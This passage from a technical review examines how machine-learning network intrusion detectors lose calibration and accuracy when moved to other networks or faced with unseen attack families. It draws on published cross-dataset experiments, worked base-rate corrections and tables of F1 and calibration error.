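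In the upload example, both types of flow occurred in the source data. A target network may also produce flows with feature values far outside the training range. The score then depends on how the fitted function extrapolates.

A decision tree's score stays constant far beyond its training data. Suppose the largest upload in the training data was 50 MB, and the tree's last question about size is whether the upload exceeds 40 MB. If 49 of the 50 training flows above that value were attacks, a 60 GB video upload that reaches the same leaf also gets a score of 0.98. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) describe how a tree divides the feature space into boxes, each with a constant score, and how the outermost boxes extend to infinity. A random forest averages these constants and XGBoost adds them up, so neither becomes less confident with distance.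 The training flows in the outer leaves determine how high that confidence is.

*TabularMath* (2026) is a benchmark for models that predict numbers from tables. On its tests outside the training range, tree ensembles gave the correct answer at most 0.2% of the time, because they cannot predict a number above the largest one in their training data. A tree-based classifier predicts labels instead of numbers, but its output also stops changing once an input passes the range seen in training.

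Neural networks can become more confident with distance. Many consist of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of this type divides the feature space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the features. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, examine what happens when a feature vector is multiplied by a growing number α. Their proof has three steps:

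1. Beyond some value of α, the vector stays in one outer region.
2. In that region, the logit of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rates, one class pulls ahead of the others for almost every starting vector.
3. Its lead grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1.

The following table shows an invented two-class example in which the logit is 0.5α − 1.

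| α | Logit | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 19 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

With temperature scaling, a network still becomes overconfident, but farther from its training data. Hein and colleagues add that letting the classifier reject uncertain inputs does not help either, because it assigns these inputs high confidence. They tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by an increasing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits and 28.1 for one that classified house numbers.

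The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Flow features such as byte counts and durations often have no practical maximum. If uploads in the training data have a mean of 10 kB and a standard deviation of 20 kB, a 2 GB upload has a value of about 100,000 after standardization. Taking logarithms or capping extreme values reduces this problem.

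Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found evidence of the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which studied neural networks on eight datasets of images and text. They measured the size of each shift by how easily a simple model could distinguish the new data from the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers' outputs moved towards a constant, which was often close to the class frequencies in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so constants inside the network had more influence on the output. The pattern did not hold for some inputs, including those manipulated by an adversary.

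The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues' theory covers inputs of limited size, whereas Hein and colleagues let the input grow indefinitely. A flow with an unusual combination of ordinary values may be closer to the first case, and one with an enormous byte count may be closer to the second, but neither group tested flow records.

Falling back on class frequencies is cautious only if the classes are balanced. About one flow in eight is an attack in the University of Queensland's versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so a detector trained on them would fall back on "benign" with a confidence of about 0.88. A detector trained on the cleaned version of CIC-DDoS2019, in which about 97% of flows are attacks, would fall back on "attack" with a confidence of about 0.97.

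### Changed class frequencies

Here the share of attacks changes, but attacks and benign flows each look the same as before:

P_s(y) ≠ P_t(y), but P_s(x | y) = P_t(x | y)

Engineers can cause this shift themselves by training on equal numbers of attack and benign flows when attacks are rare in deployment. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class frequencies in its training data, so they are not valid where the frequencies differ.

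If the score was calibrated on the source network, a simple formula corrects it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flow is an attack are

P(attack | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | attack) / P(x | benign)] × [P(attack) / P(benign)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the features point to an attack, and it is the same on both networks. The second is the base odds, the number of attacks per benign flow. Dividing the equation for the target by the one for the source cancels the first bracket:

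target odds = source odds × (target base odds / source base odds)

Suppose half of the training flows were attacks, but only 1% of flows on the target network are. The base odds fall from 1 to 1/99. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 9/99 = 1/11, a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Counting flows gives the same answer. Suppose the source data contain 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign flows, and 90 of the attacks and 10 of the benign flows have a score of 0.9. The target network has 1,000 attacks and 99,000 benign flows. If the same proportion of each class has this score, 90 attacks and 990 benign flows have it, so the fraction of these flows that are attacks is 90/1,080, or about 0.083.

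The correction adds a constant to the logit, here ln(1/99), or about −4.6. Platt scaling can do this with a = 1 and b = −4.6. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here 0.5 should become 0.01. The order of the flows stays the same, but thresholds have to change. For an operator who considers a missed attack as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold of 1/11 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.91 on this target network.

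Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to alarms. He argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99, but the base odds are only 1 to 9,999. For a positive result to mean a 50% chance, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of healthy people. Axelsson's calculation applies to a yes-or-no alarm, and the odds correction extends it to every score.

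The correction depends on knowing what share of the target network's flows are attacks, which operators can sometimes estimate without labels. An error in this share has a large effect. If attacks make up 0.1% of flows instead of 1%, a score of 0.9 should become 0.009 instead of 0.083.

The assumption that attacks look the same can also fail when an operator groups all attacks into one class. Suppose most attacks on the source network were denial of service and most on the target are scans. Even if each type looks the same as before, the combined class looks different. The operator can solve this problem by correcting each type separately, multiplying each class probability by the ratio of that class's target share to its source share, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

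Prediction sets with a separate threshold for each class keep their coverage under label shift, because the flows within each class have not changed. With a single threshold for all classes, coverage can fall. For example, if the sets contain the true label for 99% of attacks and 81% of benign flows, coverage is 90% when half the flows are attacks but about 81% when only 1% are.

### Changed meaning of the same input

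Two networks can produce identical feature vectors that deserve different labels:

P_s(y | x) ≠ P_t(y | x)

A change between networks in the probability that the same traffic is an attack is often called concept shift. Suppose one machine opens short connections to hundreds of ports every night. On the source network, 95% of such flows come from intruders, and a perfectly fitted detector gives them a score of 0.95. On the target network, the security team runs its own vulnerability scanner at night, and only 5% of these flows are attacks. The detector still gives them a score of 0.95 because its inputs are the same.

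More source data would not help, since the detector was right about the source network. The two networks could also have identical distributions of features and scores, in which case comparing them would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires the true labels of flows on the target network. Conformal prediction fails in the same way. If it returns the set {attack} for each of these flows, the set contains the true label for 95% of them on the source network but only 5% on the target.

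This kind of shift often arises because the features leave out relevant context. If each flow record also showed whether the connection came from the security team's scanner, the two situations would have different feature vectors. A detector with enough examples of both could then tell them apart, and the shift would become a change in the inputs. The same flow can also get different labels because datasets use different labelling rules. For example, one dataset's makers may label everything from an attacking machine as an attack, while another's label only the harmful connections.

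### Unseen attacks

An unseen attack belongs to a class that has no examples in the training data:

P_s(y = new attack) = 0, but P_t(y = new attack) > 0

A classifier with K known classes usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = e^(logit of k) / (e^(logit of class 1) + … + e^(logit of class K))

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its K known classes always add up to 1, leaving nothing for any other class. For a type of attack absent from training, the highest probability is therefore at least 1/K, even though every available label is wrong.

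Softmax also discards information that might reveal a poor match, because only the differences between logits matter. The following two invented flows have the same probabilities:

| | Benign | Denial of service | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of flow 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Logits of flow 2 | −8 | −9.5 | −11 |
| Probabilities of both | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The second flow's logits are all lower by 10. Even if this meant the flow matched none of the classes well, the probability of "benign" would still be 0.79. Random forests have the same restriction, since the class shares in each leaf add up to 1.

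Hein and colleagues measured this effect with images. A network that classified handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images but stayed well above 0.1, the minimum possible with ten classes.

The effect of new attacks on an intrusion detector depends on its labels. If the only labels are "attack" and "benign", "attack" is correct for every new attack, and the detector may choose it if the new attack resembles a known one. If the labels are specific attack types, no prediction set can contain the true label of a new type. When 20% of flows belong to new types, coverage cannot exceed 80%, even if every set contains all known labels. An empty set would be reasonable for these flows, but it still counts as a coverage failure.

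### Changed feature extraction

The traffic itself may be the same while the software that measures it is different. If g_s and g_t are the programs that turn a packet recording r into features, then

P_s(r, y) = P_t(r, y), but g_s(r) ≠ g_t(r) for some recordings

Suppose one program ends a UDP flow after 600 seconds and another after 60. A steady 20-minute conversation becomes 2 records with the first program and 20 with the second, and each of the 20 has about a tenth of the duration and bytes of each of the 2. If attacks involve longer conversations than benign traffic, the second program also increases the share of attack records. Unit errors can be worse. If the first program records durations in seconds and the second in milliseconds, the second program's values are 1,000 times as large, which can push ordinary traffic far outside the training range.

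The conference page for *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives a hospital with different X-ray equipment as an example of changed inputs. The example fits only if identical pixel values still mean the same thing. Flow records often break this assumption. A 60-second UDP record is a complete short conversation under the 600-second limit but may be a slice of a much longer one under the 60-second limit, so P(y | x) can change as well.

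Unlike the other kinds of shift, this one can sometimes be corrected exactly. If the operator has the original packets, running the source network's software on them with the same settings removes the difference. Without the packets, the operator can correct units but cannot always reconstruct the original flows.

### Evidence from images, text and advertising data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out an early large comparison of confidence under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained neural networks on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They also tested click prediction on Criteo, a table of 37 million online advertisements with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, by randomly replacing category values at different rates.

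The table shows the median ECE across the altered versions, with the upper quartile in brackets. An ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks that start from different random values.

| Data | Unadjusted network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

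Temperature scaling, with T chosen on unaltered data, improved calibration on the images, although its errors grew as the distortion got stronger. On Criteo, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than with no adjustment. Ensembles had the lowest ECE of the three methods on images. They did not improve ECE on Criteo, although their median Brier score there was better than a single network's (0.366 compared with 0.385). Dropout, which averages predictions while switching off random parts of a network, had the lowest median ECE on Criteo, at 0.085.

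Random distortions only roughly imitate real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used images from different hospitals, scanners, places and populations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, combining five training methods with ten ways of adjusting the confidence scores after training. In one task, they trained a network on tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from two others. Class frequencies also changed in four of the eight tasks, so the results reflect mixtures of shifts.

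For single models, the most effective adjustment was to add unrelated images to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images and labelled each photograph with an equal probability for every class. With these extra images, ordinary temperature scaling performed at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. But the images often worsened calibration on source data, probably because they favour a higher temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere, including where it was already well calibrated.

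Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. They worked best when Roschewitz and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging. The texture images often made the ensembles worse. Models that started from large pretrained image networks were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Among models not adjusted after training, a combination of two training methods that discourage extreme probabilities gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of those tasks, its ECE was about half that of standard training.

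These remedies may not work for network traffic. Flow records have no obvious equivalent of texture photographs, and many intrusion detectors are tree models that do not start from a pretrained network. Ensembles did not improve ECE on Criteo, the closest of these datasets to a flow table. However, the shift in Criteo came from randomly replacing advertising categories, which is quite different from a new network or an attacker who changes tactics. The eight image tasks had fixed lists of classes, so they provide no evidence about unseen attacks.

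Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on source data failed to carry over under shift for both images and tabular data, which makes the same failure more likely in network traffic.

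## What happens to accuracy on another network's data

Detectors with near-perfect scores on one intrusion dataset usually do badly on another. Some published tests do report high scores after such a move, but most of these come from target data in which the majority of flows are attacks. There, even a program that flags every flow gets a high F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of attacks, s, so

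F1 of flagging everything = 2s / (1 + s)

A detector that labels every flow an attack has an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of flows are attacks, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. An F1 at or below the value for a dataset's share of attacks is not, by itself, evidence that a detector can tell attacks from benign traffic.

### Earlier tests

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained four classifiers on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three without further training. They used the University of Queensland's NetFlow versions of the datasets, which all have the same 43 features. Two classifiers were tree models (a random forest and the related Extra Tree) and two were neural networks (a small feed-forward network and an LSTM, which is designed for sequences). They kept the default settings to avoid tuning the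 models to the source data. They drew a million flows from each dataset and merged all attack types into one class.

BoT-IoT and TON_IoT in the table contain traffic from connected devices. The third column follows from the attack shares.

| Target dataset | Share of attacks | F1 of flagging everything | F1 after training on the same dataset | F1 after training on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
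| BoT-IoT | 99.6% | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.00–0.95 |
| TON_IoT | 64% | 0.78 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.00–0.86 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 12% | 0.21 | 0.46–0.95 | 0.05–0.58 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.10 |

Of the 48 cross-dataset combinations, 8 reached an F1 of 0.8 and 34 stayed below 0.5. All eight high scores had BoT-IoT or TON_IoT as the target. The three on BoT-IoT were lower than the score from flagging all traffic as an attack, and the five on TON_IoT were only 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Even when trained on TON_IoT itself, three of the four classifiers scored between 0.76 and 0.78, no better than flagging everything.

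The direction of transfer also mattered. Extra Tree had an F1 score of 0.95 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 0.05 in the opposite direction. Part of this asymmetry arises because F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test data, which differs greatly between the two datasets.

Layeghy and Portmann also tested anomaly detectors, which train only on benign traffic and flag whatever differs from it, and concluded that these generalise better overall. But for these detectors they used versions of the datasets with equal numbers of attack and benign flows. A detector that flags every flow gets an F1 of 0.67 on such data, so the anomaly detectors' F1 values are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

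An organisation can record its own benign traffic but may have few labelled attacks, so it might borrow attacks from other networks. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) presents a framework for this, XeNIDS, which mixes benign and malicious flows from six datasets on the premise that attacks behave similarly whatever network they target. Layeghy and Portmann report that detection in this study fell significantly when the training and test attacks came from different datasets, even though the benign traffic came from the same one, so new attacks alone can cause much of the drop in detection.

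Later papers disagree about how badly detectors failed in *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024). *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports that four classifiers in that study fell from near-perfect results within one dataset to chance level on others. *Cross-Dataset Transformer-IDS with Calibration and AUC Optimization* (Xin and Xu, 2025) reports an average MCC of about 0.3 for the same study, which is poor but better than the chance value of 0.

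### Tests from 2026

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers across UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, using the seven features the datasets share, such as duration, protocol and byte counts. Hakim and colleagues trained four models small enough for industrial devices on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 attack categories. They then ran the models unchanged on Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

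*Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It studies a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of four features into a probability. The author transferred the model among UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 (an older relative of CSE-CIC-IDS2018) and a dataset of encrypted DNS lookups (DoH).

| Source → target | Model | F1 on the target | F1 of flagging everything |
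|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 → TON_IoT | Random forest | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| UNSW-NB15 → TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| UNSW-NB15 → TON_IoT | Naive Bayes | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| TON_IoT → UNSW-NB15 | The same three models | 0.06–0.53 | 0.78 |
| Edge-IIoTset → Gotham 2025 | Four small models | 0.18–0.28 | 0.19 |
| Edge-IIoTset → WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | Four small models | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 → CICIDS2017 | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.33 |
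| UNSW-NB15 → DoH | Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Only two models in the table clearly beat flagging everything, both on Gotham 2025, with F1 values of 0.25 and 0.28.

The random forest of Hossain and colleagues was 95% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate on TON_IoT when trained and tested on the same dataset. When trained on a different dataset, it was only 40% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 38% on TON_IoT. The published precision and recall imply that in the cross-dataset test on TON_IoT it flagged about 62% of benign flows but only 38% of attacks, so reversing every prediction would have made it more accurate. Logistic regression's 78% accuracy on TON_IoT is not evidence of successful transfer, because the model flagged practically every flow and about 78% of the flows are attacks. Comparing the same-dataset and cross-dataset results exaggerates the effect of changing networks,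 because the same-dataset tests used every available feature and the cross-dataset tests used only seven.

All four of Hakim and colleagues' models had an F1 of 0.97 on unseen flows from Edge-IIoTset. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, their decision tree caught 98% of attacks but also flagged about 99% of benign flows, so its accuracy was only 8%. The tree's F1 rose to 0.53 on a second WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample that the study calls balanced. The precision and recall imply that about 37% of the flows in that sample were attacks, compared with 7% in the natural mix. Flagging every flow in the second sample would give an F1 of 0.54. The tree's recall was the same in both samples, so the higher F1 comes from the class mix.

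*Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* chose each alarm threshold on source data and left it unchanged on the target. The detector trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 98% of benign flows in CICIDS2017. The detector trained on CICIDS2017 flagged almost nothing on either of its targets, so its F1 was close to zero. Accuracy can hide this second kind of failure, because a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate on a network where one flow in 1,000 is an attack.

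The transferred detector's F1 of 0.89 on DoH slightly exceeds the 0.87 of a detector trained on DoH itself, but attacks make up 93% of this dataset. The published figures imply that the transferred detector caught about 83% of attacks and flagged 40% of benign flows. It separated the classes to some degree, but that rate of false alarms would overwhelm most analysts.

### Missing attack families, not the passage of time

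Moving between datasets changes the network, the range of attacks and often the features at once. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* separates two possible causes of failure within one dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It trains a random forest, LightGBM (which adds up many small trees, like XGBoost) and a small neural network on 60% of the flows and tests them on the other 40%, using a random split and two time splits. One time split divides each class separately, so every attack type appears in training. The other divides the whole recording at a single cutoff.

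| Model | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, time within class | Macro-F1, single cutoff | ECE, random | ECE, time within class | ECE, single cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.734 |
| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.826 |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.829 |

The split within classes changed macro-F1 by at most 0.02, whereas the single cutoff lowered it by almost 0.8, so attack families missing from the training data explain nearly all of the fall. The seven families that occurred only after the cutoff include password guessing over SSH and floods from the attack tools HOIC and LOIC-UDP. The random forest's recall was zero for each of the seven.

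Zero recall was inevitable because a classifier cannot output a label it never saw in training. Macro-F1 also counts an attack given the wrong attack label as an error, even though an analyst would still get an alert, so a score of 0.02 does not measure how many attacks would have raised no alert. The preprint attributes the failure to missed attacks, since the random forest flagged only 0.11% of benign flows.

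The author also checked for simpler explanations. Training on randomly shuffled labels gave a macro-F1 of 0.065, about what guessing among 15 classes would produce. This indicates that the test procedure was not leaking the answers, but the check would not detect near-copies of a flow on both sides of a random split, because shuffling gives them unrelated labels. When the test flows were repeatedly resampled, the gap between the random split and the single cutoff was 0.75 to 0.80 for the random forest. That range reflects chance variation in the test flows but not in the choice of dataset.

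Splitting the data by time gives only a limited test. After cleaning, only 54 flows of the password-guessing attack on the file server remain, all from the same 97 minutes, so the detectors train on about 32 flows and are tested on the 22 later ones. The results show that the detectors recognise the rest of an attack after training on its beginning, but not whether they would recognise the same type of attack months later, with another tool or target.

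Calibration was more sensitive to time than macro-F1 was. Even when training included every attack family, ECE was eight to nine times as high on later traffic as with the random split, although it stayed below 0.03. With the single cutoff, ECE exceeded 0.7. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it compares splits on only one laboratory dataset. In a separate test on CIC-DDoS2019, its random forest did worse than chance.

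### Causes in the datasets

Laboratory datasets contain patterns that a classifier can use without learning what attacks look like. For example, the labels in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 depend partly on each flow's addresses, so a classifier that receives the addresses as features can learn the labelling rule. It then scores almost perfectly on a random split, but the addresses of the laboratory's attack machines don't identify attackers on another network.

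A model trained without addresses can still rely on ports. Hakim and colleagues credit Engelen and colleagues (2021) with showing that the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on a widely used benchmark. To limit this shortcut, Hakim and colleagues replaced each port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, or higher. Their decision tree still relied mainly on ports. Its five most influential features were all port categories, which together accounted for 83% of total importance.

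The most influential category was "no destination port". It occurred in 40.5% of attack flows in Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42% in Gotham 2025 and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Hakim and colleagues consider this dependence sufficient to explain the failure, but it is not sufficient for WUSTL-IIoT-2021, where the tree caught 98% of attacks even though almost none were in this category. The tree's main problem there was false alarms, and explaining those also requires comparing the port categories of benign traffic.

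Layeghy and Portmann reached a similar explanation with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. They found features whose values corresponded closely to "attack" or "benign" in one dataset but not in the others.

Datasets can also contain mistakes. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* cites Liu and colleagues (2022), who examined CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found errors in the labels and in how the dataset makers ran the attacks. For example, a misconfigured attack tool might never complete a connection, but its one-packet flows would still have the label "denial of service". A detector can then learn that one-packet flows are attacks and score highly on a random split, because the same mistake affects the training and test data. On another network, most one-packet flows may be ordinary failed connections, so the detector would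 raise false alarms. Errors in the target dataset lower the measured score of even a good detector.

Differences in feature names can cause failures unrelated to traffic. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 share 45 features, but software that keeps only identical names would silently retain just 24 of them because of spelling differences such as "flow_byts/s" and "flow_bytes/s". Filling missing columns with zeros creates another problem. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 does not record TCP flags, the markers that open and close connections, so Hakim and colleagues set all four flag features to zero, even though a zero in the training data meant that a flag was absent, not that it was unrecorded.

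Category codes can cause the same kind of confusion. Hossain and colleagues converted protocols and services into integers, which works across two datasets only if both use the same numbering. If 1 means TCP in one dataset and UDP in the other, the model applies what it learned about TCP to UDP traffic.

Better alignment would remove these errors but probably not most of the failures. Layeghy and Portmann used datasets with identical features, and transfer between them still failed in most cases.

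### Claims that detectors transfer well

Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, report an accuracy of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15, and describe this as strong generalisation across datasets. But they trained a separate network on each dataset, with three hidden layers for the first and four for the second. For UNSW-NB15, they also changed the class balance of the training data and tested on a balanced sample. Without any balancing, the detector caught only 0.3% of denial-of-service flows. The results show that a similar design can work on both datasets when trained on each, but not that a detector trained on one would work on the other. This matters because their proposed system responds without an analyst when confidence is at least 0.95.

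Xin and Xu trained their detector on NSL-KDD and tested it on UNSW-NB15. The detector is a transformer, a neural network that weighs the relationships among all its inputs, and it was trained partly to rank attacks above benign flows. Its F1 on UNSW-NB15 was 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a more conventional neural network. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign flow, was 0.80, compared with 0.64.

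Xin and Xu do not make clear whether they adjusted the transformer with labelled target data. One passage describes calibration on a small labelled sample from the target dataset, and another describes calibration on source data. They used Platt scaling, which can move flows across the alarm threshold, so target labels could have improved the F1. The labels would not have affected the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The paper gives an AUC of 0.80 in one place and 0.86 in another for the same transfer. It also has an unfilled placeholder for the input size and thanks a research team at "XYZ University". The paper is therefore weak evidence that transformers transfer better. Even if its figures are correct, an F1 of 0.55 is far below the 0.97 that the model reached after training on UNSW-NB15.

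Apruzzese and colleagues report a large improvement when the training data include attacks from several networks. This can help an organisation with few recorded attacks, but it is a form of retraining and does not test a detector on attacks it has never seen. Mixing datasets is also risky because, if the benign flows come from one network and the attacks from another, a classifier can score well by learning to tell the two networks apart.

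Hakim and colleagues measured how much labelled target data their models needed. They updated each one with increasing numbers of flows from Gotham 2025 and tested it on a separate half of the sample. The decision tree, which they retrained on the old and new data together, did not improve until it had 14,805 target flows, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The LSTM reached 0.59 with 2,961 flows but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The feed-forward network improved only from 0.26 to 0.29, and a small convolutional network did not improve with any amount of new data they tried.

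## Unseen attacks labelled benign with high confidence

A detector that misses attacks can still be useful if its confidence drops when it is wrong, because an operator can send low-confidence flows to an analyst. This safeguard fails when the detector labels an attack benign with high confidence. Alalawi measured how often this happens by running the same detectors on familiar and shifted data.

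### Calibration on familiar and shifted data

Alalawi trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models with fixed settings on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Alalawi split each training file into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for familiar test data, then also tested the models on the benchmark's official test file. The results are averages over three random splits of the training data. Each training file and its official test file come from the same benchmark, so the shift is within a benchmark, not between datasets.

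| Benchmark | Model | ECE, familiar data | ECE, official test file | Macro-F1, official test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.56 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.55 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.34 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.44 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.50 |

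All six detectors looked well calibrated on familiar data. On the official test files, expected calibration error (ECE) rose to between 0.170 and 0.209 for NSL-KDD but stayed between 0.025 and 0.068 for UNSW-NB15, where the random forest's ECE fell slightly.

The UNSW-NB15 detectors made many mistakes, but their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. Their macro-F1 was generally lower than that of the five-class detectors, partly because they had to choose among ten classes.

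### Which flows the detector gets wrong

XGBoost's results on the NSL-KDD test file differ greatly between classes. In a Remote-to-Local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine over the network, for example by guessing a password.

| Class | Recall | ECE for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.97 | 0.203 |
| Denial of service | 0.83 | 0.065 |
| Scanning | 0.64 | 0.034 |
| Remote-to-Local | 0.08 | 0.116 |
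| User-to-Root | 0.10 | 0.002 |

About 43% of the test flows are normal, 33% are denial of service, 11% are scans and 13% are Remote-to-Local attacks. Weighting each class's recall by its share gives an accuracy of about 77%. If the detector is overconfident at every confidence level, as Alalawi's reliability diagram suggests, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average confidence at about 0.98. That confidence implies about 2 errors per 100 flows, but the detector made about 23.

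Most of these errors were attacks that it labelled benign. In Alalawi's cost figures for a threshold of 0.5, the average cost per flow was 0.99 when a missed attack counted as five false alarms and 1.97 when it counted as ten. The extra five units per missed attack added 0.98, so missed attacks made up about 20% of all flows (0.98/5), or roughly a third of the attacks in the file.

The detector overestimated the probability of normal traffic and underestimated that of Remote-to-Local attacks. Assuming the errors for each class all go in one direction, its average probability for normal traffic was about 0.63, while the true share was 0.43. For Remote-to-Local attacks, the average was about 0.01 and the true share was 0.13. An operator looking for flows with even a modest probability of Remote-to-Local would find few of these attacks.

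### Why the size of the shift does not predict the harm

To measure each shift, Alalawi trained another random forest to tell familiar flows from flows in the official test file, using 5,000 of each. The area under its ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 if the two groups look the same and 1 if every test-file flow scores higher than every familiar one. The AUROC was 0.87 for NSL-KDD and 0.81 for UNSW-NB15, yet XGBoost's ECE on the official test files was almost five times as high for NSL-KDD. Alalawi warns that the two AUROC values come from different features and are only roughly comparable.

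AUROC measures how well a classifier can separate old flows from new ones, whether or not the change affects the detector. Suppose new software slightly shifts a timing feature in every flow, but the detector doesn't use that feature. A classifier could separate old from new flows perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the detector's confidence would be as reliable as before. Now suppose that 80% of new flows look exactly like the old ones and the other 20% belong to a new attack that the detector labels benign. Even the best possible classifier can do no better than chance on the unchanged flows, so its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is lower than for the harmless timing shift.

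Alalawi attributes the difference between the benchmarks to attack types that appear only in NSL-KDD's test file, since UNSW-NB15 has the same attack categories in its training and test files. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two benchmarks, which also differ in traffic, features and number of classes. The share of attacks also rises from 47% in NSL-KDD's training file to 57% in its test file. The results by class combine known and new attack types, so they do not show how much of the error comes from the new ones.

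### Leaving out one attack family at a time

A more controlled test is to remove a single attack family from the training data. Alalawi did this for seven of the nine families in UNSW-NB15, using an XGBoost detector. The detector had only two labels, "attack" and "benign", so it could still label an unseen attack correctly.

The table's first two numeric columns show how well a random forest trained on each attack family can separate that family from benign traffic and from other attacks. The other columns give the recall for each family with and without it in the training data, and the average probability of "benign" that the detector assigns to the family's flows when it has not seen that family in training.

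| Family | AUROC, family against benign | AUROC, family against other attacks | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | Average benign probability, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 0.942 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Exploits | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Shellcode | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Denial of service | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
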